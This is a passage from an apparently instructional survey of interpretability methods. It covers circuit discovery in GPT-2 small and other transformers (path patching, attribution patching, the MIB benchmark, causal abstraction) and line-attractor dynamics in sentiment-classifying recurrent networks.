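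On the sentences about John and Mary, adding noise and swapping words picked out different heads in GPT-2 small. Noise made one early head look harmful, although earlier work had found that this head helps by detecting the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the early layers into states they don't normally reach, which breaks the head's usual behaviour. They recommend swapping words but don't claim that noise always exaggerates. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, swapping words gave the sharper peaks.

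### A result that depended on the reference

Gao and Gao met the same problem when they tested whether the heads they had identified were sufficient for the label task. They kept those heads and replaced the output of every other head at the last position, where the model chooses a label. The identified heads did no better than random heads when the replacement values were averages over ordinary text. They did much better when the values came from another prompt of the same kind with the same pair of labels. The table gives the margin in nats for two types of label, rare words and symbols such as "foo" and "bar".

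| Heads kept | Ordinary-text mean, rare | Ordinary-text mean, symbols | Matched resampling, rare | Matched resampling, symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.13 | 0.55 | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| Identified heads | −0.79 | −0.88 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Random heads | −0.83 | −0.79 | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| None | −0.82 | −0.81 | 0.19 | −0.14 |

The last row isolates the effect of the reference because it keeps no heads in either test. The row for the identified heads doesn't, because Gao and Gao had extended that set from 67 heads to 79 before the matched test. For rare labels, changing the reference alone moved the margin by about one nat, almost as much as the intact model's entire margin. The ordinary-text averages were 2.5 times further from the heads' usual outputs than averages over the task's own prompts. Replacing about a thousand heads with these values probably gave the late layers a hidden state unlike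 any they had processed before, so that it made little difference which heads remained.

The result differed again with matched averages, where the 79 heads kept a margin of 0.88 for rare labels and 0.33 for symbols. Gao and Gao say in summary that the heads keep about 60%, but the share ranges from roughly half to three quarters, depending on the labels and the reference. Because they replaced heads only at the last position, the test covers how the model reads the labelled examples but not how it stores them at earlier positions.

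Their first attempt at matched resampling mistakenly took replacement values from the next prompt in the file. The dataset stored each prompt twice in a row, with the same sentences but different labels, so the "replaced" heads still had information about which class was correct. For symbol labels, the 79 heads appeared to beat the intact model by 0.49 nats, but they did 0.28 nats worse than it when the replacement values came from a suitable prompt. In another dataset, the next prompt had the same sentences with the two labels swapped, so the replacement values contained evidence for the wrong answer.

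## When does a circuit explain how a model does a task?

An ablation can show that an attention head matters for a behaviour. To explain the behaviour, a researcher also has to know what input the head receives, what it does with that input, and which later parts of the model use the result. A circuit is a hypothesis about all of this for one task. In the best-known example, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, completes sentences such as "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

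### The indirect-object circuit

The right completion is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small scored the indirect object above the subject ("John") 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A simple procedure is enough to solve the task:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
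2. Discard any name that occurs twice.
3. Output the name that remains.

Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads do most of this work. (The conference abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* counts 28.) They sort the heads into seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | The word after the first "John" | Copy "John" onto that word |
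| Duplicate-token | 3 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and write its position |
| Induction | 4 | The second "John" | Attend to the word after the first "John" and also signal its position |
| S-inhibition | 4 | The last word, "to" | Attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | The last word | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
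| Negative name mover | 2 | The last word | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | The last word | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

They found these heads by working backwards from the output. At each stage they needed to know which heads feed directly into a part they had already identified. Ordinary activation patching can't show this, because a patched head may act through other heads in between. They therefore developed path patching, which tests the direct connection from a sender to a receiver:

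1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and store the activations from both.
2. Run the original sentence again. Give the sender its activation from the three-name version, hold every other head at its original activation, and record what reaches the receiver.
3. Run the original sentence once more with the recorded value in the receiver. Let everything after the receiver respond, and measure the logit difference.

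In step 2, the change can reach the receiver only through the residual stream and the feedforward blocks, because no other head can respond to it.

With the logits as the receiver, three heads in layers 9 and 10 stood out because patching any of them sharply lowered the logit difference. On average, 59% of these heads' attention was on "Mary". To test whether the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the hidden states of many names, multiplied them by each head's matrix $W_{OV}$ and converted the results to logits. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

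The next receivers were the name movers' query vectors, which help determine where these heads attend. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had a large effect. Patching all four moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John", so Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads (S for subject). These heads send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. By patching in outputs from sentences with swapped names or positions, the researchers could reverse each signal separately. The results roughly follow

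$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where each $S$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 when the signal concerns an unrelated name. With both signals reversed, the formula predicts −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16. The model then preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

Path patching showed that the S-inhibition heads depend on the duplicate-token and induction heads, which supply the position signal. Altering that signal in their outputs did at least 88% as much damage as altering it in the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name without moving it did less than 8% as much.

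There is separate evidence about what the name movers and S-inhibition heads read, what they write and what uses their output. There is less evidence about the earlier heads. Induction heads usually help continue a repeated pattern, but here they seem to provide a pointer to a position, and Wang and colleagues did not work out how.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole. Let $M$ be the full model and $C$ the circuit. For any set of heads, let $F$ be the average logit difference after mean ablation of every head outside that set. The averages used for ablation came from sentences with the same template but three different names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name occurs twice.

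Faithfulness compares $F(C)$ with $F(M)$. The difference was 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56, so the circuit alone preserved 87% of the behaviour.

A circuit can be faithful and still omit parts that the model uses. In network A of the last section, where either of two units is enough to produce the output, a circuit with only $h_1$ is perfectly faithful but leaves out $h_3$. The completeness test looks for such omissions by removing the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit and from the model, then comparing them again:

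$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

If $K$ contains just $h_1$, the circuit outputs 0 and the network still outputs 1, which reveals the missing unit. A complete circuit should give a small difference for every possible $K$. There are too many sets to check, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets that a program built one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible. The first two kinds gave small differences, but the circuit failed the third and hardest test, where differences reached 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole logit difference. The sets the program found mixed heads from several classes, and nobody has a clear interpretation of them.

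Minimality asks whether the circuit contains heads that it doesn't need. For each head $v$, the researchers looked for a set $K$ that makes the head's contribution visible:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

For a name mover, $K$ might contain the other heads that could replace it. Every head changed the result by at least 1% of the model's logit difference, but that threshold is low, and some heads contributed very little.

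Faithfulness isn't enough, because a less complete circuit can score higher on it than a more complete one. A smaller circuit, with only 13 heads and no backup or negative name movers, had a logit difference within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's. But it behaved very differently from the model once the researchers removed whole classes of heads, because self-repair kept the model working.

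All of these tests left the feedforward blocks in place. Removing any single block other than the first did little harm, but removing all the blocks after the first made the model unable to do the task. The circuit describes only the attention heads, so it leaves out some necessary work that the feedforward blocks do.

The account did lead to a successful prediction. If the model picks "Mary" because only "John" occurs twice, a second "Mary" should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of cases in which the model ranked the wrong name higher rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. An extra "John" lowered it to 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

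The circuit explains why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", which is easier than explaining why it writes "Mary". The model gave the correct name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% in its own run of the task, so an average over mostly successful comparisons leaves many failures unexplained.

### Finding circuits automatically

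Most researchers now automate the search with a program that treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and feedforward blocks. An edge runs from each node $u$ to every later node $v$ that receives its output. Since $v$'s input is a sum of earlier outputs, the program can patch one edge by replacing only $u$'s share of that sum.

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, so testing them one at a time is slow. Their search by activation patching took about five hours for a single prompt in GPT-2 Large, a bigger model in the same family. Attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all edges at once, took less than ten seconds.

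The estimate comes from calculus. Let $x_v$ be the input to $v$ on the clean prompt, and let $z_u$ and $z'_u$ be the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts. If $D(x_v)$ is the logit difference as a function of $v$'s input, the exact effect of patching the edge is

$$D(x_v + z'_u - z_u) - D(x_v)$$

For a small change, the effect is roughly the size of the change times the slope, which is the first term of a Taylor expansion:

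$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_{x_v} D$$

The two runs of the model give every $z_u$ and $z'_u$, and one backward pass gives the gradient at every node. Apart from its sign, the resulting estimate is gradient × input with the corrupted activation as the baseline.

Attribution patching also has the same saturation problem as other gradient-based attribution methods. Suppose the logit difference is $\min(1, 2a)$, where the activation $a$ is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers the logit difference by 1, but the slope at $a = 1$ is zero, so attribution patching gives the edge a score of zero.

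The integrated-gradients version, known as EAP-IG, averages the slope over $m$ inputs between the corrupted and the clean prompt. Let $e$ and $e'$ be the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts. The score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_v} D\,\Big|_{\,e' + \frac{k}{m}(e - e')}$$

If $a$ rises evenly from 0 to 1 in the example and $m$ is 5, the slopes are 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.8, so the score is −0.8, close to the true effect of −1. In a real model, moving the whole prompt along this path changes many activations at once, so the average slope can still differ from the effect of patching one edge. Another variant, which takes more compute, interpolates between activations inside the model, one layer at a time.

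When a researcher uses attribution to explain an output directly, it is hard to tell whether the scores are right. In a circuit search, each score is a forecast of an experiment that she can actually run. The program keeps the edges with the highest scores, patches all the others with corrupted activations and measures how much of the behaviour remains:

$$f(C) = \frac{D(C) - D(\varnothing)}{D(M) - D(\varnothing)}$$

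Here $\varnothing$ is the model with every edge patched, and a value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model. Gradients only choose the candidates, which an intervention then tests, so they can be useful even when they are inaccurate. But the program returns only a list of edges, whereas the indirect-object circuit was informative because it came with descriptions of what each part does.

### Attribution graphs

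Attention heads and feedforward blocks often do several jobs, so a graph of them can be hard to read. In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, whose nodes are mostly features with narrower meanings. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's feedforward blocks using many features, few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feedforward outputs of that layer and later ones.

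To explain one response, they substitute the transcoder for the feedforward blocks. They hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values from the original run, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original. With those values fixed, the influence of an active feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is linear:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ the total weight of the paths between them. The graph shows the strongest of these influences from the prompt to the output.

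This replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but only because the error terms make up any difference, and whatever passes through them remains unexplained. Because the attention weights are fixed, the replacement model also doesn't explain why a head attended where it did. For the sentence about Mary and John, an attribution graph could show that a head carried "Mary" to the last position. It would not show the effect of the S-inhibition heads on the name movers' attention, which is how the model discards the repeated name.

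Wu and Barez object that replacement models often reconstruct activations poorly and may not work in the same way as the original model. A researcher can respond by changing a feature's activation in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. This tests only the paths she checks. The rest of the graph still describes the replacement model and may not describe the original.

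### The MIB benchmark

Researchers used to test each search method on their own prompts with their own measures, so the results were hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a common test with fixed pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. It covers GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B on four tasks: indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. For indirect objects, the private test set uses names that don't appear in the public data.

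Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards. If $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, the two measures are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit-model distance (CMD) is a better measure of whether a circuit explains the model than the circuit performance ratio (CPR). CPR is higher when the circuit does the task better, while CMD measures how far the circuit departs from the full model in either direction, so lower is better. A perfect copy of the model would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. A circuit with twice the model's logit difference at every size would have a better CPR, 2, but a worse CMD, 1. This can happen if a search leaves out components that lower the correct answer's logit, such as the negative name movers.

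The table gives CMD for the indirect-object task in two models. The last column gives the AUROC for telling circuit edges from other edges, where higher is better. It comes from a small model that the researchers trained to use a known circuit for the task, so they could check the edges directly.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
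| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, between prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, between activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

EAP-IG between prompts did best on average across the benchmark. Surprisingly, exact patching, which attribution patching estimates, did badly on Qwen-2.5 and worse than random scores on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for exact patching because it is slow, which may partly explain these results. Exact patching also measures each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of changing thousands of edges together. Attribution patching has the same weakness, so the comparison doesn't show why its circuits were better.

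On the hardest task, the more difficult science questions, the best CMD in Llama-3.1 was 0.18, which is worse than the 0.01 for indirect objects.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark. One successful team averaged the scores from several search methods. Another noticed that some edges help on certain samples of a task and hurt on others, so it repeated the scoring on resampled prompts and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. This gave some of the lowest CMD scores, but it did much worse than the standard methods on the colour questions in Llama-3.1, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.09 for the best standard method. An edge with an unstable sign may well be part of how the model handles individual prompts, even if it doesn't belong in an average circuit.

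### Testing an algorithm by causal abstraction

A faithful circuit shows where a computation takes place, but several algorithms might use the same parts. Causal abstraction starts from a proposed algorithm and tests whether parts of the network play the roles of the algorithm's variables.

Take two-digit addition. One possible algorithm adds the last digits, stores whether to carry a one, and uses the carry when it adds the tens. For 17 + 25 the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. For 30 + 47 the carry is 0. An interchange intervention transfers the carry from the second problem to the first:

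1. In the algorithm, compute 17 + 25 with the carry set to 0. The last digit is still 2, but the tens add up to 3, so the answer becomes 32.
2. In the network, run 30 + 47 and store the activations that supposedly represent the carry.
3. Run 17 + 25 in the network with those activations in place of its own.

If the network answers 32, this pair supports the hypothesis. An answer of 77, the sum in the second problem, would suggest that the activations contained the whole answer. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree.

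A variable may not correspond to particular neurons, so distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for directions in the hidden state that represent it. Let $h_b$ be the state on the base problem (17 + 25) and $h_c$ the state on the other one. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, the new state is

$$h_b + QQ^\top (h_c - h_b)$$

This replaces only the part of $h_b$ that lies along the chosen directions. Training adjusts $Q$ to make the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible, and the researcher then tests $Q$ on new pairs. Even good agreement doesn't prove that the model normally uses these directions.

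The second half of MIB tests variables in this way. Llama-3.1 answered 96% of the addition problems correctly, but DAS reached only 65% agreement for the carry variable in the best layer. For Gemma-2, the results were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a form that linear directions can't isolate. A circuit search could find the parts that matter for addition in either case, so its success wouldn't show whether the model has a carry variable.

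Multiple-choice questions make the difference clearer. Suppose the correct answer to a base question is the fourth option, D, and another question labels its options W, X, Y and Z, with X correct. If an activation stores the position of the answer, transferring it from the second question to the base question should make the model answer B, the base question's second option. If it stores the letter itself, the model should answer X. A patching experiment that measures only the fall in D's logit would not distinguish the two outcomes. In Llama-3.1, the model gave the answer predicted by position 91% of the time with DAS in the best layer, compared with 68% when the entire hidden state was replaced.

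The same approach refined the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues had found a name signal and a position signal but had not located them separately within the four S-inhibition heads. When Mueller and colleagues assigned whole heads to the signals, the best fit gave position to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 (written as layer and head) and the name to head 8.10. Using DAS to select directions within the heads reduced the mean squared error from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for the name. Predictions of the logit difference were still typically off by more than 1.4, so the simple two-signal formula only roughly describes what the heads do.

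The benchmark also tested features from sparse autoencoders, which are meant to find more meaningful units than the ordinary dimensions of the hidden state. The features were no better than those dimensions at isolating the variables.

### Twenty necessary edges and thousands of sufficient ones

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) found in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* that the parts of a model that a behaviour needs can be very different from the parts that are enough to produce it. Researchers often speak of "the" circuit for a task as if the two were the same. The study gave four models pairs of prompts such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for a thing. It measured the average logit of about 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of nouns for things. It kept only the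 pairs on which a model favoured the right kind of noun for both prompts, a little under half.

They used EAP-IG to search for the smallest circuit that restored at least 85% of the behaviour in a run on the corrupted prompt. They also ablated the 20 highest-scoring edges in the full model and compared the damage with that from ablating other sets of 20 high-ranking edges.

| Model | Edges in the sufficient circuit | Faithfulness without the top 20 edges | Faithfulness without the most damaging other 20 |
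|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 0.014 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.031 | 0.741 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.056 | 0.696 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.015 | 0.583 |

These results are compatible. Imagine a model in which one edge carries information about the verb and 100 parallel edges each carry 1% of its effect to the output. Cutting the first edge destroys the behaviour, but a circuit needs that edge and 85 of the parallel edges to reach 85% faithfulness. Finding the necessary edge shows where the model is vulnerable but explains almost nothing about how it chooses a noun. The sufficient circuit is also somewhat arbitrary, because any 85 of the parallel edges would work.

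Something similar may be happening in the real models. One of the most important connections ran from the token vectors to the first feedforward block, where the verb enters the computation. The two prompts differ only in the verb, so replacing the connections that carry the verb in is almost the same as giving the model the other prompt. Faithfulness would then fall to nearly zero whatever the later layers do.

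That possibility also weakens the evidence from the search for a backup circuit. Punzo and colleagues removed the top 20 edges and searched the rest of the graph, but found no circuit with faithfulness above 0.06. They take this as further evidence that the edges are necessary. But if information about the verb can enter only through those edges, the search would find nothing even if the model had many redundant paths after them.

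The sufficient circuits also depended on the exact form of the task. When the prompts came from another dataset and named entities replaced the nouns, GPT-2 small's original circuit was right 5% of the time, compared with 86% for the full model. Punzo and colleagues therefore describe their circuits as relative to the task, not as a complete or unique account.

Wu and Barez look for a circuit that explains a single response. A search on one prompt is noisy, so they also run it on up to nine paraphrases and keep whichever circuit best reproduces the model's behaviour on the original. Their measure of success is

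$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{D_{\text{model}} - D_{\text{circuit}}}{D_{\text{model}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}\right|,\; 1\right)$$

where each $D$ is a logit difference, the last one from the full model on the corrupted prompt. On exam-style multiple-choice questions, circuits with 5,000 of the 386,713 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct averaged about 0.6. Searching on the original question alone took 200,000 edges to reach that level. Picking the best of ten circuits invites lucky successes, but on astronomy questions the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until they had more than 50,000 edges.

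To test whether each circuit was necessary, Wu and Barez removed it and kept its complement, all the remaining edges. The complements scored low, which they interpret as support for the circuits' necessity. But complements scored low for every search method, even when the circuit itself matched the model poorly, so a low score can't distinguish a good circuit from a bad one. NDF also penalises departures from the full model in both directions. A complement that favoured the right answer much more strongly than the full model did would score zero, even though the removed circuit wasn't necessary for that answer.

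Both studies show that a reported circuit is usually one adequate set of edges, found by a particular search for a particular contrast between prompts. The overlap between several such sets may be more informative than any one of them. For one indirect-object prompt, Wu and Barez compared the circuits from the original wording and five paraphrases with a circuit averaged over 1,000 prompts. Each of the seven circuits had 500 edges, and 66 edges appeared in all of them. Those 66 are good candidates for a common mechanism, though the overlap doesn't show that the model could complete the sentence with them alone.

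## What does the movement of the hidden state reveal in recurrent networks?

The parts of a transformer circuit each have their own weights, whereas a recurrent network applies the same update rule at every step. A researcher therefore has only one step to understand, but the network may repeat it hundreds of times before it gives an answer. The mathematics of dynamical systems suits this situation because it describes where a system comes to rest, how it moves near its resting points and how it responds to an outside push.

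In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied this mathematics to networks that judge whether a review is favourable. They trained three gated designs, which were LSTMs, gated recurrent units (GRUs) and update-gate networks, as well as simple tanh networks, called vanilla networks. The texts were Yelp reviews, IMDb film reviews and single sentences from film reviews. After the last word, each network computes a score $w^\top h_T + b$ from its final hidden state $h_T$, and a positive score means a favourable review. The vector $w$ is called the readout.

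The activity of single units in these networks looks like noise, although single units can matter in other tasks, such as subject–verb agreement. The hidden state as a whole follows a much simpler pattern. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. In an LSTM trained on Yelp, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the hidden state, while an untrained LSTM's states varied in many more directions. The trained network's state starts near the middle of this small space and drifts towards one end during favourable reviews and towards the other during unfavourable ones. Words like "amazing" and "horrible" push it in opposite directions, and neutral words barely move it.

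### Finding the fixed points

A network that adds up evidence over a long review has to hold its running total still while it reads words that carry no evidence. Maheswaranathan and colleagues therefore looked for fixed points, hidden states that the update leaves almost unchanged when the input is zero. (Zero is a reasonable stand-in for an uninformative word here, because the average of all the word vectors is very close to zero.) If $F$ is the update rule and $N$ the number of units, the quantity to minimise is

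$$q = \frac{1}{N}\,\lVert h - F(h, 0) \rVert^2$$

The search starts from a state that the network visited while processing a review and adjusts $h$ by gradient descent until $q$ is below $10^{-8}$. At that value, a typical unit changes by less than 0.0001 in one step. Repeating the search from many starting states gave about 500 approximate fixed points for each network.

The arrangement of the fixed points shows what information the network can store. A network with a single stable fixed point would eventually lose all information about what it had read. With two stable fixed points, it could store a verdict but not the strength of the evidence. A continuous line of fixed points can store any value in between, because the state stays wherever the last informative word left it. The line is called a line attractor if the state also returns to it after being pushed away.

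### Linearising the update

Near a fixed point $h^*$, the update is approximately linear. Let $\Delta h_t = h_t - h^*$. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\Delta h_t \approx J^{\text{rec}}\, \Delta h_{t-1} + J^{\text{inp}}\, x_t$$

The recurrent Jacobian $J^{\text{rec}}$ holds the partial derivatives of the next state with respect to the current state, and the input Jacobian $J^{\text{inp}}$ holds those with respect to the current word vector $x_t$. A word's immediate push on the state is $J^{\text{inp}} x_t$, and the recurrent Jacobian determines what happens to that push as more words arrive. After $k$ further words, what remains is

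$$(J^{\text{rec}})^k J^{\text{inp}} x_t = \sum_a \lambda_a^k\; r_a\, \big(\ell_a^\top J^{\text{inp}} x_t\big)$$

The sum runs over the modes of $J^{\text{rec}}$, which are patterns of activity that evolve independently of each other. For each mode, the left eigenvector $\ell_a$ determines how much of the push enters the mode, the eigenvalue $\lambda_a$ is the factor by which the mode grows or shrinks at each step, and the right eigenvector $r_a$ is the direction in which the mode moves the state.

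A made-up network with two units shows why the left and right eigenvectors both matter. Let

$$J^{\text{rec}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5. For the eigenvalue 1, the right eigenvector is (1, 0) and the left eigenvector is (1, 2). Suppose one word pushes the state by (0, 1). Over the next steps the push becomes (1, 0.5), (1.5, 0.25) and (1.75, 0.125), and it approaches (2, 0). The 2 is the dot product of the left eigenvector and the original push, (1, 2) · (0, 1). Another word pushes the state by (2, −1), whose dot product with the left eigenvector is 0. That push becomes (1, −0.5), then (0.5, −0.25), and shrinks toward zero. If the readout uses only the first unit, the first word has no immediate effect on the score but a lasting one later, while the second has a large immediate effect that disappears.

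### How long the network remembers

A mode with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as $|\lambda|^t$. Writing this as $e^{-t/\tau}$ gives its time constant in tokens,

$$\tau = \left| \frac{1}{\ln |\lambda|} \right|$$

which is the time after which about 37% of a signal remains. In the Yelp LSTM, the slowest mode had a time constant of roughly 1,000 tokens and the next two had time constants of about 100. The average Yelp review has about 175 words. An eigenvalue of 0.999 gives a time constant of about 1,000, and $0.999^{175}$ is 0.84, so 84% of a signal from the first word is still there at the end. An eigenvalue of 0.99 gives about 100, and only 17% remains. With an eigenvalue of 0.5, less than 0.1% remains after ten words. Only a few directions of the hidden state can therefore carry an opinion from the first sentence of a review to the last.

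### Four predictions of the line-attractor hypothesis

If the networks store a running total on a line attractor, four things should be true. Maheswaranathan and colleagues checked each of them:

1. The fixed points should lie along a line that points the same way as the readout. The 500 points formed a thin curve, and its main direction matched $w$.
2. Each fixed point should be stable, with one direction in which the state neither returns nor drifts. When the researchers started the network in a randomly chosen state and gave it no input, it almost stopped moving within a few steps. Nearly all the eigenvalues were below 1 in size, and only a few were close to it.
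3. Favourable and unfavourable words should push the state in opposite directions near every fixed point. The amount that enters the slowest mode, $\ell_1^\top J^{\text{inp}} x$, had opposite signs for 100 positive and 100 negative words and was close to zero for 100 neutral ones. This was true all along the line.
4. The network should add these pushes up along the line. The right eigenvector $r_1$ pointed along the line of fixed points, with a much larger overlap than random directions had.

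The third test is less independent than the others because the researchers chose the positive and negative words by their weights in a bag-of-words classifier, a simple model that gives every word a fixed weight and adds the weights up. The test therefore partly shows that the LSTM and the simpler model classify the same words as positive or negative.

A probe for sentiment would probably also have found a direction close to this line, but unlike the eigenvalues, it would not show how many words the network retains that information for.

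The pattern appeared in nearly every combination of network and dataset. One exception was the vanilla network trained on Yelp, whose hidden state had an unstable oscillation.

### What the recurrent Jacobian adds to attribution

The input Jacobian is a gradient with respect to the input, so it is closely related to attribution. If the slowest mode dominates, a word that arrives $k$ tokens before the end adds approximately

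$$\big(\ell_1^\top J^{\text{inp}} x_t\big) \times \lambda_1^k \times \big(w^\top r_1\big)$$

to the final score. Gradient × input, applied to the linearised network, would give the word the same number. The dynamical analysis splits the number into how much of the word enters the memory, how much of that survives and how strongly the memory affects the output.

The word "superb", 175 tokens before the end of a review, can have the same attribution score of 0.42 in two different networks. In one, the word adds 0.5 to the memory and $\lambda_1$ is 0.999. In the other, it adds 2.44 and $\lambda_1$ is 0.99. The last factor is 1 in both. Attribution doesn't distinguish these networks, but if the reviewer adds another 175 neutral words, the contribution of "superb" falls to 0.35 in the first and 0.07 in the second.

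### Where the linear account fails

Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the LSTM's next state with the prediction of the linear approximation at the nearest fixed point. The typical error was about 10% of the length of the state. Because most words change the state only slightly, an error of this size could be large compared with the change itself.

Small errors in the approximation also build up over many steps. If it puts the largest eigenvalue at 0.99 instead of 1, one step is almost right, but after 175 steps it has lost 83% of a signal that the network still has. When the researchers ran the linearised LSTM over whole reviews, its path drifted away from the real one and its accuracy was much worse. A linear model that they trained directly on the task was only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM. A linear model can thus do the task fairly well, but this linearisation does not reproduce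 the LSTM's behaviour over a whole review.

A line attractor also ignores word order because the pushes add up, as they do in the additive network in the earlier "not bad" example. On IMDb, this addition may be nearly all the networks do, since the bag-of-words model was right 88.5% of the time and the best of the four networks 88.0%. On Yelp, the gated networks reached 95.1% to 95.8%, compared with 93.4% for bag-of-words, so they must do more than count words.

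### How "not" changes the effect of later words

To find what recurrent networks learn beyond what a bag-of-words model can, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, first shuffled the words of each Yelp review. The accuracy of their best network, a GRU, fell by about 4 percentage points, to roughly the level of a bag-of-words model. The GRU's advantage over that model therefore depends on word order.

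To see how such a network might handle order, they invented a language in which the correct answer is always known. Five of its words are worth −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. "Extremely" doubles the value of the next word, and "not" reverses the values of the next four. They trained a GRU to keep the running total, so that "good" adds 1, "extremely good" adds 2 and "not the the good" subtracts 1. The trained network had a line attractor for the total. "Extremely" pushed the state sideways off this line for one step, and "not" did so for four. While the state was off the line, the same word vector affected it differently.

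The researchers then searched for words that do this in the Yelp network. They took a point $h^*$ on the line, gave the network a single word, and measured how much the input Jacobian changed:

$$\Delta J^{\text{inp}} = J^{\text{inp}}(h^{\text{mod}}) - J^{\text{inp}}(h^*)$$

Here $h^{\text{mod}}$ is the state just after the word. For most of the 10,000 most common words, the change was tiny. Words with a large change included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", as well as some that people would be unlikely to list as modifiers, such as "two" and "poisoning".

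To find out what a modifier does to a particular later word $x$, they computed

$$w^\top \Delta J^{\text{inp}}\, x$$

For "not", this number was mostly negative for favourable words and positive for unfavourable ones. For "extremely", it strengthened both kinds, and for "the", it was close to zero. The formula is a linear estimate of the interaction that the attribution scores for "not bad" left out.

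Two directions at right angles to the line attractor accounted for 96.2% of the variation in the states that follow modifiers, so these states lie close to a plane. States after words like "not" fell on one side, and states after words like "extremely" fell on the other. The state then returns to the line, with an average time constant of 2.6 tokens along one direction and 4.3 along the other. Three words after a modifier, 32% of the displacement remains in the faster direction and 50% in the slower one, and after ten words, 2% and 10% remain.

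The input Jacobian cannot explain this return to the line. It shows that "bad" counts differently just after "not", but the recurrent dynamics determine how far into the sentence "not" still has an effect. In the invented language, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo traced this to particular modes of the recurrent Jacobian. "Extremely" mainly excited one mode that died out almost at once, while "not" excited a pair of modes that lasted longer. Removing those modes from the state destroyed the modifier's effect.

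### Testing whether the modifier subspace is necessary

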